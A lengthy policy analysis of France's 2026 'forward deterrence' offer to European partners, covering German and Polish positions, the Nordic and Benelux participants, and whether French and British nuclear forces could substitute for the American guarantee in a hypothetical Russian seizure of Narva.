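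| Paying for early warning, air defence or shelters | Yes | Working with France on early warning |
| Paying towards French warheads | Not expressly forbidden, if the money buys no control | Nothing announced |
| Carrying French weapons on German aircraft | Disputed, as it is for American bombs | France does not offer it |
| Sharing the decision to fire | No, if it gives Germany control | France does not offer it |
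| Building a German bomb | No | Nothing |

The United States has long argued that nuclear sharing is lawful because Americans guard the bombs in peacetime and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would no longer bind anyone once a general war had begun. Critics reply that training German pilots to drop the bombs already violates the treaty's purpose. Forward deterrence avoids this dispute because French crews would fly the French weapons. The two governments wrote in July that they would comply fully with their legal obligations. This has not constrained them so far, because Macron's rules are much stricter than the law.

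### What Germany would give and get

France wants mostly conventional support from Germany, and the July conclusions are more specific about it than about anything nuclear. The two countries will continue JEWEL, the early-warning project, in space and on the ground, and bring in more partners. They will explore a European defence against ballistic missiles. With Britain, they will look at missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres, including ballistic ones, and consider what the French-German company ArianeGroup can already do.

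All of this will cost far more than fuelling a few Rafales, but Germany would need much of it even if France had no nuclear weapons. That makes it much easier to defend in the Bundestag than money for French warheads would be. But the words "explore" and "look at" do not commit anyone to buying equipment. Großwald points out that the council left funding, basing and doctrine undecided, and that a military planner could not rely on the arrangement until the council settled them.

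In return, German officials can learn how the French think a war might escalate, and the chancellor has a regular channel to the French president, who alone can order a French nuclear strike. Until now, German officials have had to learn most of what they know about nuclear strategy from the Americans.

Germany also gets some influence, but only over what happens before nuclear use. A missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres could hit Moscow from anywhere in Germany, and if German forces fired one at the wrong target, they could start a nuclear crisis that the French president would have to handle. France therefore has its own reason to ask what Germany plans to do. Owning such missiles would probably give Germany more bargaining power in the steering group than any financial contribution, but it does not have them yet.

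Hosting French aircraft would add less risk for Germany than for Sweden or Poland, since Germany already hosts American nuclear bombs.

### The parties, the polls and a German bomb

Merz's Christian Democrats and their coalition partners since 2025, the Social Democrats, both accept nuclear sharing. Some Christian Democrats have wanted to go further with the French. In June 2025 Jens Spahn, who then led the party's group in the Bundestag, called for a discussion about German or European participation in the French and British arsenals. If participation meant shared control, it would conflict with both treaties, and Macron has flatly refused it. The Left party wants the American bombs removed from Germany and rejects a European replacement.

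In a Forsa survey in March 2025, just under a third of German adults supported a German bomb. Younger Germans may be more open to it. *Rehearsing nuclear war*, an article hostile to nuclear sharing, cites polls in which most people aged 18 to 24 wanted nuclear weapons for the German armed forces. But this age group makes up fewer than one in ten adults, and those who said yes may not have considered that a German bomb would break the Two Plus Four Treaty, or that Germany would be a target for years before it had a working arsenal.

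The government's promise to respect its legal obligations rules the option out for now.

### Talk without a plan

The security researcher Aylin Matlé is unimpressed by the pace. In *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, a September 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, she accepts that the political momentum is real and that German participation in a French exercise would matter politically. But she thinks it could run out, for two reasons.

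One problem is that Europeans agree that Russia is the main threat but not on how to respond. Poland wants nuclear-capable forces on its own territory. Germany wants to keep relying on nuclear sharing and American leadership, supplemented by the French offer, while Britain is expanding its role in both. Matlé thinks these positions are compatible in principle, but she objects that nobody has worked out how the overlapping arrangements would operate together.

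The other is a shortage of concrete steps. She recommends starting small, with what already exists. The Nuclear Planning Group has run nuclear consultations for six decades, and Germany and several other allies have long experience of nuclear sharing. She sees the practical task as finding out how forward deterrence can connect with these arrangements and perhaps strengthen them.

Her charge that Europe lacks concrete steps was already a little harsh in September. By then, France and Germany had a steering group with a defined agenda, had completed a visit to Nörvenich and had set a deadline for an exercise. Flatoff records that France had also held steering group meetings with Sweden in April and Poland in July. The British and Swedish exercises followed within three months of her article.

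She is right about the connection with NATO. Apart from the formula that French cooperation adds to nuclear sharing, Paris and Berlin have published nothing about how the two arrangements would work together in a war. Germany is well placed to start on this, since it belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group and its chancellor co-chairs the Franco-German group. As a modest first step, both governments could settle who does what if the same German base, tankers or Eurofighters are needed for a NATO nuclear operation and a French one on the same day. Germany has a limited number of each and has now offered them to two nuclear forces that do not plan together.

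## Poland and the northern states

Germany already hosts American nuclear bombs and also wants nuclear cooperation with France. Poland has sought nuclear protection from both the United States and France, but so far has secured only talks with France and no American bombs. The Nordic countries joined the French plan despite having kept nuclear weapons off their soil in peacetime for decades.

### Why Warsaw asks both

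On 7 March 2025, two days after Macron's televised address, Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament that Poland was in serious talks with France about the French nuclear offer. He also said Poland should pursue the most modern military capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons, but did not specify what he meant. Notes from Poland (2026), an English-language news site, lists him among those who have hinted at an independent Polish deterrent.

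Polish presidents have mostly looked to the United States for nuclear protection. *Poland Reignites Nuclear Sharing Conversation* (Rosa Hernández, 2022) reports that President Andrzej Duda offered in October 2022 to host American nuclear weapons, and that the Biden administration rejected the idea. Duda said again in 2024 that Poland was ready to host them. According to Notes from Poland, Tusk's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said he didn't understand why Duda had done so, since as far as he knew the president had already heard that this was not under consideration.

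Duda repeated the request on 13 March 2025, six days after Tusk's speech, according to the Associated Press' *President Duda calls on US to place nuclear weapons in Poland* (2025). The Bulgarian news site Fakti quotes him as arguing that NATO's borders moved east in 1999, when Poland joined, and that the alliance's infrastructure should follow. Bases in Poland would shorten the flight to Russia, but they would also be within easy reach of Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, which is a good reason to keep the bombs further west.

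Duda also welcomed Macron's offer. It makes sense for Poland to want both American and French nuclear protection, because the United States has far more warheads and more ways to answer a small nuclear attack, while France is close enough to have more to fear from a war in Poland.

Tusk and Macron signed a friendship treaty at Nancy on 9 May 2025. Each country promised to help the other, including by military means, if it came under armed attack. This adds little to their existing obligations as members of NATO and the European Union. The treaty also created a yearly summit, first held in Gdańsk on 20 April 2026. Macron and Tusk discussed joint exercises and closer nuclear cooperation there, according to The European Conservative's *Macron Floats Nuclear Shield for Europe in Poland Talks* (2026).

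The firm results of the Gdansk summit were conventional. According to PISM's *First Polish-French Intergovernmental Summit in Gdansk* (2026), the two governments adopted a plan for military cooperation from 2026 to 2028, and their defence ministers signed a declaration on satellite communications. Poland joined the French exercise ORION for the first time in 2026, and France is due to return to the Polish exercise DRAGON in 2027. This cooperation may do as much for Poland as the nuclear talks, because a French president would find it much harder to treat a war there as another country's problem if French soldiers were fighting in it.

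### The government and the president

On 2 March 2026, the day of the Île Longue speech, Tusk confirmed that Poland was in talks about joining forward deterrence. By then Karol Nawrocki, who is close to Trump and to the opposition Law and Justice party (PiS), had succeeded Duda as president. His foreign policy chief, Marcin Przydacz, complained that the government had not informed Nawrocki (Notes from Poland, *Polish president's office casts doubt on joining French nuclear deterrent programme*, 2026). The government leads defence policy, but the president is commander-in-chief.

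Przydacz doubted that France had enough weapons to protect Poland, and said Poland's first priority should be nuclear sharing with the United States. Mariusz Błaszczak, a former PiS defence minister, said the French programme must not push the Americans out of Europe, which the French say they don't want either. Neither man addressed whether an American president would still risk a nuclear war for Poland, the question that had made Macron's offer attractive.

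The Polish-French steering group held its first meeting on 10 July in Paris. The Polish foreign ministry's *First meeting of Polish-French Steering Group for Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports only that the delegations discussed European security and outlined the scope of more detailed talks.

In August the government and the president's office quarrelled publicly about hosting nuclear weapons. Paweł Zalewski, the deputy defence minister, met the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, at NATO headquarters on 27 August. When reporters asked afterwards whether a larger American presence in Poland might include nuclear weapons, Zalewski said Poland did not want warheads on its territory but did want to take part in NATO's nuclear deterrence, and that NATO had opened a way to do so without hosting them.

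Przydacz called this "bizarre, absurd" and contrary to Polish policy, and said Poland did want the warheads. Błaszczak said that refusing them amounted to giving up on nuclear sharing. That is true of nuclear sharing as Belgium practises it, with American bombs kept at a Belgian base for Belgian pilots to drop. Poland already has a smaller role. *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* (Marcuz, 2026) lists it with Denmark, Norway and Sweden among the countries whose conventional forces support NATO's nuclear operations. Polish F-35s might one day carry bombs from a base in another country, though Zalewski did not discuss this.

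The most damaging criticism came from Stanisław Koziej, a retired general who had headed the National Security Bureau under a president allied with Tusk's camp. He called the statement a strategic mistake, because Putin ought to know that Poland might host nuclear weapons. Zalewski replied that deterrence comes from real capabilities rather than intentions, and above all from capabilities that Poles themselves decide to use. By that standard, American bombs and French missiles would deter little, since a foreign president controls each. Koziej had the better argument, because Poland gave up a possibility that Russia would have had to plan for and announced no gain in return.

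Notes from Poland reports that Tusk has also indicated he would not want to host French nuclear-armed aircraft. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, reaffirmed Poland's interest in both the American and the French arrangements but avoided the subject of hosting. So the government seems to want to take part in both without having either ally's warheads in Poland, while the president wants American warheads there. The government's reluctance is less of an obstacle for France than for the United States, because France does not intend to store nuclear weapons abroad and its Rafales could visit a Polish base without them.

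### What Polish analysts want from Paris

In July 2025, PISM's *France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence* recommended more frequent visits to NATO's eastern flank by French nuclear-capable aircraft, larger French and British arsenals, and a deeper dialogue with Poland. Within eight months, Macron had announced a larger French arsenal, temporary deployments and a dialogue, which covered most of these recommendations.

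PISM's analysts also insisted that nuclear protection could not replace conventional forces, which would be a more proportionate and believable answer to an invasion.

OSW, the Polish state think tank for eastern affairs, was warier after the speech. Macron expects large arms projects to support the policy, but OSW pointed out that Europe has a modest record on them. Poland takes part in one, the long-range missile project ELSA, which OSW considered little more than a political declaration.

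OSW also noted that Macron wants forward deterrence to strengthen his case for arms control talks with Russia. ICDS's *Macron adds European flavour to French deterrence* (2026), from a think tank in Tallinn, warns that this could make his task harder with the eastern members of the EU and NATO, who remember that his 2020 offer came with a call to rebuild trust with Moscow. Macron has since said that Europe must become strong first, which suits Warsaw better.

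### A Polish bomb

Nawrocki has gone further than asking for American weapons. On 15 February 2026 he told an interviewer that he strongly supported Poland joining a "nuclear project". Asked whether he meant nuclear sharing or a Polish programme, he spoke only of a path to "Polish nuclear potential" that respected all international regulations, as quoted in Notes from Poland's *President calls for Poland to seek nuclear deterrent* (2026). He did not know whether the Americans would allow it but wanted to begin preparatory work anyway, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Poland Considers Developing Nuclear Program*.

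The government did not rebuke him. A day later Kosiniak-Kamysz publicly backed Polish research and development related to nuclear weapons, as reported in Polskie Radio's *Polish defense chief backs developing nuclear weapons research capacity* (2026). The two camps were closer on this subject than on hosting.

Nawrocki's condition nearly rules out the project. Poland, like Germany, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, but it has no equivalent of Germany's Two Plus Four Treaty that would still bind it if it left. While it remains a member, it could lawfully train scientists and develop a civilian nuclear industry under inspection. That would shorten the route to a bomb, but Poland would be starting far behind, since it has no nuclear power station in operation and no plant for making weapons material.

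American opposition is the larger obstacle. Colby has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" a Polish, German or Scandinavian bomb. Poland buys many of its most important weapons from the United States and relies on American troops. If it started a nuclear weapons programme because it feared losing the American guarantee, it might lose the guarantee years before it had a bomb.

Many Poles like the idea all the same. In an IBRiS poll just before Macron's speech, 50.9 per cent said Poland should acquire a nuclear weapon, 38.6 per cent said it should not, and the rest were unsure. In Germany a year earlier, just under a third had supported a national bomb. VoxNews' *Poland is considering having its own nuclear bomb* cites another Polish poll, without naming the pollster, in which support was almost 58 per cent. Support is probably less firm than either Polish poll suggests. The IBRiS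 question mentioned neither the cost nor American opposition, and a respondent could say yes while thinking of American bombs on Polish soil.

### Who the ten partners are

On 26 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that France was working with ten European countries on forward deterrence. Other outlets that retold the report differed on which countries were involved. The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent* gives the number as ten but lists only nine. Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026) lists the same nine plus Greece.

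Meduza's list fits the earlier record. Greece was among the eight countries Macron named in March. Norway had become the ninth by June, according to Marcuz and the Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Finland had only expressed interest in June but had joined by the time of the October report. The ten are therefore Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. The omission of Greece looks like a mistake.

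Meduza reports that Italy declined to take part. Marcuz wrote in June that France was also in discussions with the Czech Republic, which was not on the October list.

### The Nordic and Benelux positions

The reasons in the table come from public statements by each country's leaders, except those for the Netherlands and Belgium. For these two countries, the best source is what European officials told the *Journal* about the plan in general. France may temporarily send aircraft to any partner that agrees.

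| Country | Joined | What it has agreed to | Weapons on its territory | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | March 2026 | Talks; a steering group, which first met on 23 April; a first exercise in November | Sees no need for them in peacetime | To strengthen collective nuclear deterrence |
| Denmark | March 2026 | Talks | Policy since 1957 against hosting them in peacetime | The same, in a joint statement with Sweden |
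| Norway | Between March and June 2026 | Talks | Policy since 1957 against hosting them in peacetime | To supplement American protection |
| Finland | Between June and October 2026 | Talks and a share of information | No plans to host them in peacetime, though the law now allows it | To be informed and involved, and to give Russia a "strategic dilemma" |
| Netherlands | March 2026 | Talks | Already hosts American bombs | To supplement American protection |
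| Belgium | March 2026 | Talks | Already hosts American bombs | To supplement American protection |

Sweden has moved fastest of the six. Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden and France in nuclear weapons meeting* reports that the April meeting produced a roadmap for further work, and the exercise followed seven months later. In March the Swedish and Danish prime ministers, Ulf Kristersson and Mette Frederiksen, had jointly announced that they were accepting a French invitation to discuss nuclear deterrence. Denmark had a more pressing reason for looking to France than it gave, since the American president had been demanding Greenland.

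Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said the plan "supplements the nuclear guarantees that were already there", The Jerusalem Post reports. All the partners say roughly the same. This has an obvious diplomatic purpose, but it also accurately describes what France has offered. The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich finds that forward deterrence offers no concrete alternative if the American arrangements within NATO collapse. France briefed American officials before the speech, knowing that many allies would hesitate to join without their support.

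Finland has changed the most. By July 2026 its president, Alexander Stubb, had signed a law permitting the import, transit and storage of nuclear weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland and France launch nuclear umbrella talks*. He still says Finland has no plans to host them in peacetime.

These peacetime limits barely constrain France, because it does not fly live nuclear weapons in peacetime or plan to store them abroad. The difficulty would come in a crisis, if a French president wanted to send armed Rafales to Sweden as a warning to Moscow and the Swedish government thought this would provoke the war it was trying to avoid. France alone decides whether to fire its weapons, but it needs a host country's consent to deploy them there, so Sweden could refuse to let the aircraft land.

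The French plan offers the Netherlands and Belgium a smaller role than the one they have now. Their pilots train to drop American bombs, whereas French crews would carry the French missiles. A minister from a partner country told the *Journal* that France would let allies take part in its deterrence as much as the Americans do. That is nearly true for Norway and Poland, which support NATO's nuclear operations with conventional forces, but not for the Netherlands and Belgium.

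### What the north adds to the French force

France had nine partners in June, and Marcuz estimates that their territory nearly quadruples the area from which French nuclear aircraft can operate. The number of suitable bases matters more than the area, and France has only about 40 land-based Rafales to spread across those bases.

The northern bases would also open new routes and, Marcuz notes, new targets in the Arctic. He doesn't name the targets, but the most important is the Kola Peninsula, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines. The Finnish air base at Rovaniemi is about 425 kilometres from Severomorsk, the headquarters of Russia's Northern Fleet. That is within the French cruise missile's estimated range, so a Rafale could fire at Severomorsk from above Rovaniemi.

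A few Rafales in Lapland would force Russia to move air defences north, leaving fewer elsewhere. But Moscow might also see them as preparation for a counterforce strike on its submarines, even though French presidents have usually described their targets as an enemy's centres of power, not its nuclear forces. The deployment that would worry Russia most is probably also the most likely to make it act early. Marcuz reports that Russia has already held strategic exercises that its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, linked to the new French doctrine.

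The northern air forces could also help with a French nuclear raid. Marcuz describes such a raid as about 20 combat aircraft with a few tankers and a radar aircraft, and expects allies to contribute only a handful of jets with special abilities, such as stealth or the suppression of air defences. France has no stealth fighter, but all of the six countries in the table except Sweden fly or have ordered one, the American F-35. Those aircraft would be useful for as long as the United States supplies parts and software for them, so the French plan relies on American goodwill here too.

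### The Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not in the scheme, although they are more exposed to Russia than any of the ten partners except perhaps Finland and Poland. Fayet, in Ifri's *French Forward Deterrence*, gives several reasons. The Baltic governments think first about conventional defence and quick reinforcement. They still find the American guarantee credible and don't want to seem to be drifting away from it. They also have less experience with nuclear policy than France or Britain.

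She does not think this leaves them unprotected. A Russian invasion of one of them would damage NATO's credibility and set a precedent that France could hardly ignore. More than 350 French soldiers serve with NATO in Estonia, and aircraft from the French Strategic Air Forces recently went to Lithuania for an exercise.

Fayet says the Lithuanian visit was not a nuclear signal as such. Marcuz says that any visit by the same force to a partner country now carries a nuclear meaning, implicit or explicit. If both are right, sending a Rafale to Sweden, which is a partner, gives Russia a nuclear warning that sending one to Lithuania does not, although Russia is more likely to target Lithuania. France could fix this by inviting the Baltic states to join the initiative. Latvia and Lithuania seem interested. Their presidents have discussed the initiative, and RBC-Ukraine reported in July that Lithuania's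 president had announced the repeal of his country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons.

### Ten separate conversations

France has set up a separate bilateral group with each of its ten partners. According to the *Journal*'s report, defence officials in the partner countries have often had to call one another to compare what the French have told them. Ten countries make 45 possible pairs, so keeping everyone informed through these calls takes far more work than a single meeting of all eleven countries would.

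The arrangement lets Finland rule out weapons in peacetime without holding up Sweden's exercises, and lets France avoid anything resembling NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where members might expect a say. It also lets France tell different partners different things, and the phone calls suggest that the partners want to check whether it does.

The risk is greater in a crisis. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns of fragmented signals to Russia, friction over bases and anxiety about American protection unless Paris coordinates carefully with NATO allies. France might, for example, send Rafales to Poland as a warning in the same week that NATO was keeping its nuclear aircraft at home to ease tensions. Moscow would have to guess which signal to believe. Marcuz is much more enthusiastic about the French plan, but he also wants it coordinated with American and British forces.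 He wants a new body to do this, separate from the Nuclear Planning Group, which he expects France to keep avoiding.

Stubb told the *Journal* that nobody knew where the process would end and that it would probably take 10 to 15 years. On that schedule, the process has to survive two or three French presidential elections. According to The Jerusalem Post, France kept full control of its weapons partly to make the policy acceptable to Marine Le Pen's party, which led the polls for the spring 2027 election. ICDS adds that France coordinated the March speech with some partners to make the policy hard for a later president to reverse. But steering groups and exercises are easy to stop. By early December 2026, Britain and Sweden were the only partners publicly known to have held an exercise with France under the new arrangements.

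## Could the two arsenals replace the American guarantee against Russia?

The Baltic states are the hardest test, because they are among the allies Russia could attack most easily and none of them has joined the French plan. Suppose Russian troops seize Narva, an Estonian border city of about 50,000 people, most of whom speak Russian. Moscow announces that the operation is over and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO tries to retake the city. The American president says this is Europe's problem. France and Britain then have to decide what their nuclear forces can do for Estonia.

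Bunde, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Deterrence Gap*, warn that if the alliance with the United States collapsed, Russia could follow a similar sequence, seizing a limited piece of NATO territory and shielding it with threats of limited nuclear use. They think Moscow might expect a small nuclear strike to break the alliance's will to fight. According to RAND Europe's *Understanding Russian strategic culture and the low-yield nuclear threat*, short-range nuclear weapons have a prominent role in Russian defence planning, partly as a way to coerce opponents and manage escalation. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, so Moscow could hold France and Britain responsible for a counterattack that only Estonians and Poles had carried out.

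Europeans would want to deter Russia from taking Narva and, if that failed, from using a nuclear weapon on the troops they sent to recover it. The historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman argues in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* (2025) that French and British weapons provide limited deterrence against conventional aggression and stronger deterrence against nuclear use. This makes sense for Narva, because few Russians would believe that France would start a nuclear war over a small Estonian city, but they might well believe that it would answer a nuclear strike that had just killed French soldiers.

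### What each capital could threaten

| | To get Russia out of Narva | If Russia used a small nuclear weapon on the counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Large conventional reinforcements, with a risk of nuclear use on any scale | One low-yield weapon or many, including strikes on Russia's nuclear forces |
| Paris | Troops, aircraft and, if the president saw a threat to vital interests, one nuclear warning strike | The warning strike, then full retaliation |
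| London | Reinforcements for its troops in Estonia, with a deliberately vague nuclear threat behind them | Trident missiles from the submarine on patrol, possibly with a lower-yield warhead |

The American entries offer more choice because the United States brings three kinds of force. Gilli and Nicoli (2025), in *How can Europe’s nuclear deterrence trilemma be resolved?*, distinguish between strategic nuclear weapons to threaten punishment, tactical ones to deny the enemy a military success or send a signal, and conventional forces to defend and reinforce. An American president could answer a Russian strike near Narva with a bomb of less than a kiloton or a submarine warhead of about eight kilotons, and still have thousands of weapons in reserve.

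France has one limited option, a warning strike, which it has said it would never repeat. Britain has no such rule, but every missile it fired would come from the submarine on which its whole deterrent normally depends. A launch would give Russia a clue to that submarine's position. If Russia ignored a French warning and a British missile, both governments would soon have to choose between giving way and attacking Russian cities.

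Bunde and colleagues note that Europe also has no adequate satellite system of its own to give early warning of missile launches. Submarines at sea could retaliate without one, because they would not have to leave port before the missiles landed. But a French president who had just ordered a warning strike would urgently need to know whether Russia had replied with one missile or 200. Early warning would also give Rafales on the ground a few minutes to take off.

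The largest gap is in conventional forces. American law now requires at least 76,000 US troops in Europe. If they left, Europeans would need more soldiers, and more of the tanker aircraft, reconnaissance and means of attacking air defences that the United States mostly provides. Freedman thinks European countries could in principle match or exceed Russia's conventional forces over time, especially after Russia's losses in Ukraine.

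Whether European troops could retake Narva matters more than any new nuclear weapon would. If they could, Moscow would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war to keep the city, and if they could not, Paris and London would have to threaten to start one. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2025) warns that if the United States stayed out of a crisis and Europe had no credible deterrent of its own, the result could be "strategic paralysis".

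### Why small forces might be enough

In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara held American forces to a demanding standard, the ability to destroy about a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Today about 35 million people, a quarter of Russia's population, live in its 16 cities of more than a million. France and Britain normally have roughly 120 warheads at sea, enough for seven per city. These would not kill everyone there, so they would fall short of McNamara's standard, but it is hard to imagine a Russian leader accepting the loss of all 16 cities in exchange for Narva.

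That assumes the warheads would get through Russia's defenses. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI considers the ability to strike Moscow central to the credibility of both forces, according to Kyiv Post's *Moscow’s Expanding Air Defenses May Undermine Europe’s Nuclear Arsenal*.

Freedman attributes the size of the American arsenal to the arms race and to the US Strategic Air Command's wish to cover every possible target, not to the requirements of extended deterrence. In his view, no number of weapons could solve the problem of credibility once the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability. Washington relied on what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". The Soviets could not rule out that the United States would use nuclear weapons for its allies, even though the allies could not be sure of it.

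Like the United States, Britain and France can deter Russia through the risk that a war might escalate out of control. They also have more at stake in a European war than the United States does, as the French strategist Bruno Tertrais has argued and Freedman repeats. French and British soldiers already in Estonia would probably be among the first casualties, which would make it harder for either government to stand aside.

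Freedman also complains that critics test the two forces against a scenario that assumes several earlier failures. Before mounting a large attack on NATO, Russia would have to subdue Ukraine and rebuild its army while Europeans neglected theirs. He is right that preventing these failures matters more than planning for them. But seizing one border city takes far fewer troops than a large invasion, so less would have to go wrong before Russia could attack Narva. Freedman writes that French and British forces "cannot be a full substitute" for American ones, though they pose a risk that no Russian leader could ignore.

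### Why the threat is hard to believe

The most serious objection to Freedman's argument comes from two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Vipin Narang, whom he quotes at length. They argue that neither Britain nor France could limit the damage from a Russian attack on its own territory, and that both would therefore have strong incentives to "sit out" a nuclear conflict elsewhere in Europe. Russia would know this and might feel comfortable using nuclear weapons early.

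Suppose Russia explodes one small nuclear weapon over troops assembling west of Narva and kills 2,000 of them. The French president orders the warning strike, and Russia replies by destroying the air base at Saint-Dizier. The president can then either launch the submarine's missiles, after which Russia would probably destroy Paris, or accept defeat with most of France intact. Russia's leaders could work through these steps beforehand and conclude that the president would never order the warning strike.

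Britain's small size makes the choice worse. *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026) cites the Strath Report, a 1955 British government study which suggested that only ten thermonuclear weapons could destroy the country. Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so Britain would lose far more than Russia in a full exchange, which would worry many British voters.

An American president would face a similar choice, but could postpone the suicidal option for longer because the United States has many smaller ones. Bunde and colleagues believe the United States can threaten limited retaliation without accepting its own destruction as inevitable, because it could also destroy many of Russia's weapons. This overstates the American advantage, since enough of Russia's missile submarines and mobile launchers would almost certainly survive to ruin the United States.

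Hoell examines four reasons for having independent British and French forces and asks what would become of them without the American guarantee:

- **They complicate Russian decisions.** This would still be true, since even a small arsenal creates a risk nobody can calculate.
- **They make a disarming attack on the alliance harder.** This would turn into a weakness, because Russia could concentrate on destroying two small forces with no American one behind them.
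- **They can aim at targets that matter more to Europeans.** This would lose much of its purpose, because there would be no American target list to add to.
- **They insure against American abandonment.** Europe would already be making its claim on the insurance.

Hoell also doubts that Russia and France mean the same thing by unacceptable damage, since Russia has tolerated very heavy casualties in Ukraine. But those casualties are weak evidence of how the Russian government would view losing Moscow in an afternoon. It has lost soldiers gradually, many of them paid volunteers from poor regions, while the capital, where the leadership is based, has stayed mostly safe.

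The required size of the French arsenal is harder to settle. On one reading of Cold War doctrine, France needed to be able to kill as many people as the Soviet Union could kill in France. Hoell asks, as an illustration, whether protecting Germany too would mean being able to kill 152 million Russians, the combined population of France and Germany. Russia has fewer people than that, which suggests that the requirement cannot sensibly grow with the number of allies.

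Despite his criticisms, Hoell concludes that small arsenals would preserve enough uncertainty to have deterrent value without the United States, "imperfectly, and at growing cost". That seems right, but they would deter some Russian actions better than others. In the Narva case, the two forces would give Russia a serious reason not to use a nuclear weapon, especially if French and British troops were in the way. The arsenals would do much less to keep Russia out of the city or make it leave. Without stronger European armies, they could replace only part of the American guarantee.

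### What Russian experts have written

Deterrence depends on what Russia's leaders believe, and there is little direct evidence of that. The next best evidence is what Russian military experts write. RAND Europe's *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents*, which the British Ministry of Defence paid for, reviewed what these experts published on the two forces between 2010 and 2024. It found that they rarely discussed either force as part of NATO's deterrence, because they tended to see NATO as a tool of American policy.

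Russian experts took both arsenals seriously as weapons. *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?* (Wolford, Black and van Hooft, 2025) quotes a Russian military publication's claim that the British force "guarantees unacceptable damage to any aggressor". But Russian authors doubted Britain's independence. The academic Oleg Prikhodko wrote in 2021 that relying on American missiles bound Britain to American strategic interests for many years. Wolford and colleagues think such authors confuse dependence on American industry with a lack of control over launches. If Moscow makes the same mistake, it might assume that London would stay out in the Narva case because Washington had.

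Even Russians who understand the difference might expect the British force to weaken. Freedman expects that if the United States stopped supporting it, difficulties would begin after about six months, as submarines finished their patrols and went in for long refits.

The Russian authors considered the French force, by contrast, highly credible and independent, but most did not think it was aimed at Russia. They saw French leaders as less hostile than British or American ones, and one noted that Macron was probably the only major European politician who did not publicly treat Russia as a pariah. But another thought France's vital interests could include its international obligations. Wolford and colleagues infer that Russian thinkers probably already considered the French force an extended deterrent in practice. That inference is hard to reconcile with their finding that the force "hardly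 played a role" in Russian thinking before 2022, and one author is weak evidence for it.

Russian officials have paid more attention since then. In March 2025, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called Macron's offer a threat to Russia. In July, his deputy, Sergey Ryabkov, said Moscow would take account of the "aggregate potential" of the two arsenals. These statements may reflect real concern, but Moscow also has an interest in frightening European voters away from the plan. Marion Messmer of Chatham House told Euronews (2025) that Russia would invariably take a European-only deterrent less seriously, though a joint Franco-British offer could help.

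The study covers only public writing, while the officers who plan Russia's nuclear strikes work in secret, and it ends just before Macron's offers became more specific. It still challenges the common claim, which Hoell makes, that Russian planners have consistently had to account for the British and French forces as independent variables. Wolford and colleagues conclude that Russia did not include those forces in its nuclear planning to a significant degree. Nobody outside Moscow can settle this, but Hoell's argument that separate decisions complicate Russian planning is weaker if the planners have mostly thought about only Washington's.

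The Russian experts worried much more about conventional long-range missiles, which Moscow treats as strategic weapons. RAND Europe therefore advises European governments to consider the deterrent effect of these missiles alongside their nuclear forces. After a small Russian nuclear strike near Narva, Europe could use the missiles to destroy the base that launched the strike without using a nuclear weapon itself.

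### Five options, none of them good

Bunde and colleagues compare five options by whether an adversary would find them credible and whether governments could carry them out. They wrote the comparison for the European Nuclear Study Group, which the Munich Security Conference and two academic institutes set up in 2024, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *European Experts Call for Urgent Action to Maintain Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*.

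| Option | Who decides on nuclear use | Would Russia believe it? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep relying on the United States | The US president | Strong forces, doubtful commitment | Washington may demand more in return |
| Give France and Britain a larger role | The French president and the British prime minister, separately | Yes for their own defence, less so for allies | Few limited options; domestic opposition to full protection for Europe |
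| Create a shared European arsenal | European governments together, or one European official | Doubtful with a joint decision, much likelier with one official | France and Britain would have to give up control; probably illegal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Build new national arsenals | Each new nuclear state | Yes for the owner, once its weapons could survive an attack | Illegal under the treaty, very expensive, and vulnerable while under construction |
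| Rely on conventional forces alone | Nobody | Probably not | Perhaps 15,000 long-range missiles and very high defence spending |

A shared European arsenal appeals to people who doubt that a French president would risk Paris to defend Tallinn, since a European authority would have a stake in defending both. The only version that governments might conceivably accept would require 20 of them to agree on its use. It is also the version less likely to work, because they might not reach a decision before Russia had finished its attack. A single European official could decide quickly, but this would require something close to a European state.

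Bunde and colleagues recommend relying on the United States for the foreseeable future while strengthening the French and British role and building up conventional forces. They distinguish the steps that would make the two arsenals a better supplement to American protection from those that would let them replace it.

As a supplement, each country could build one more submarine and keep two permanently at sea. At current loadings, about 240 warheads would be at sea instead of 120, and an enemy would have to find four submarines instead of two. France could also form a third nuclear squadron of about 20 Rafales and put lower-yield warheads on some of its cruise missiles. Hoell writes that France already plans two more squadrons.

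To replace the American guarantee, France and Britain would have to expand their arsenals enormously or persuade allies that they would sacrifice their own homelands for Europe. Many analysts think replacing it would require larger strategic arsenals, more tactical weapons near the front line, and possibly advance permission for commanders to use them. Neither government appears to want this, and advance permission would contradict France's insistence that only the president can give the order. The United States spends about 10 per cent of its roughly $850 billion defence budget, or some $85 billion a year, on nuclear forces, while France and Britain each spend less than ten billion.

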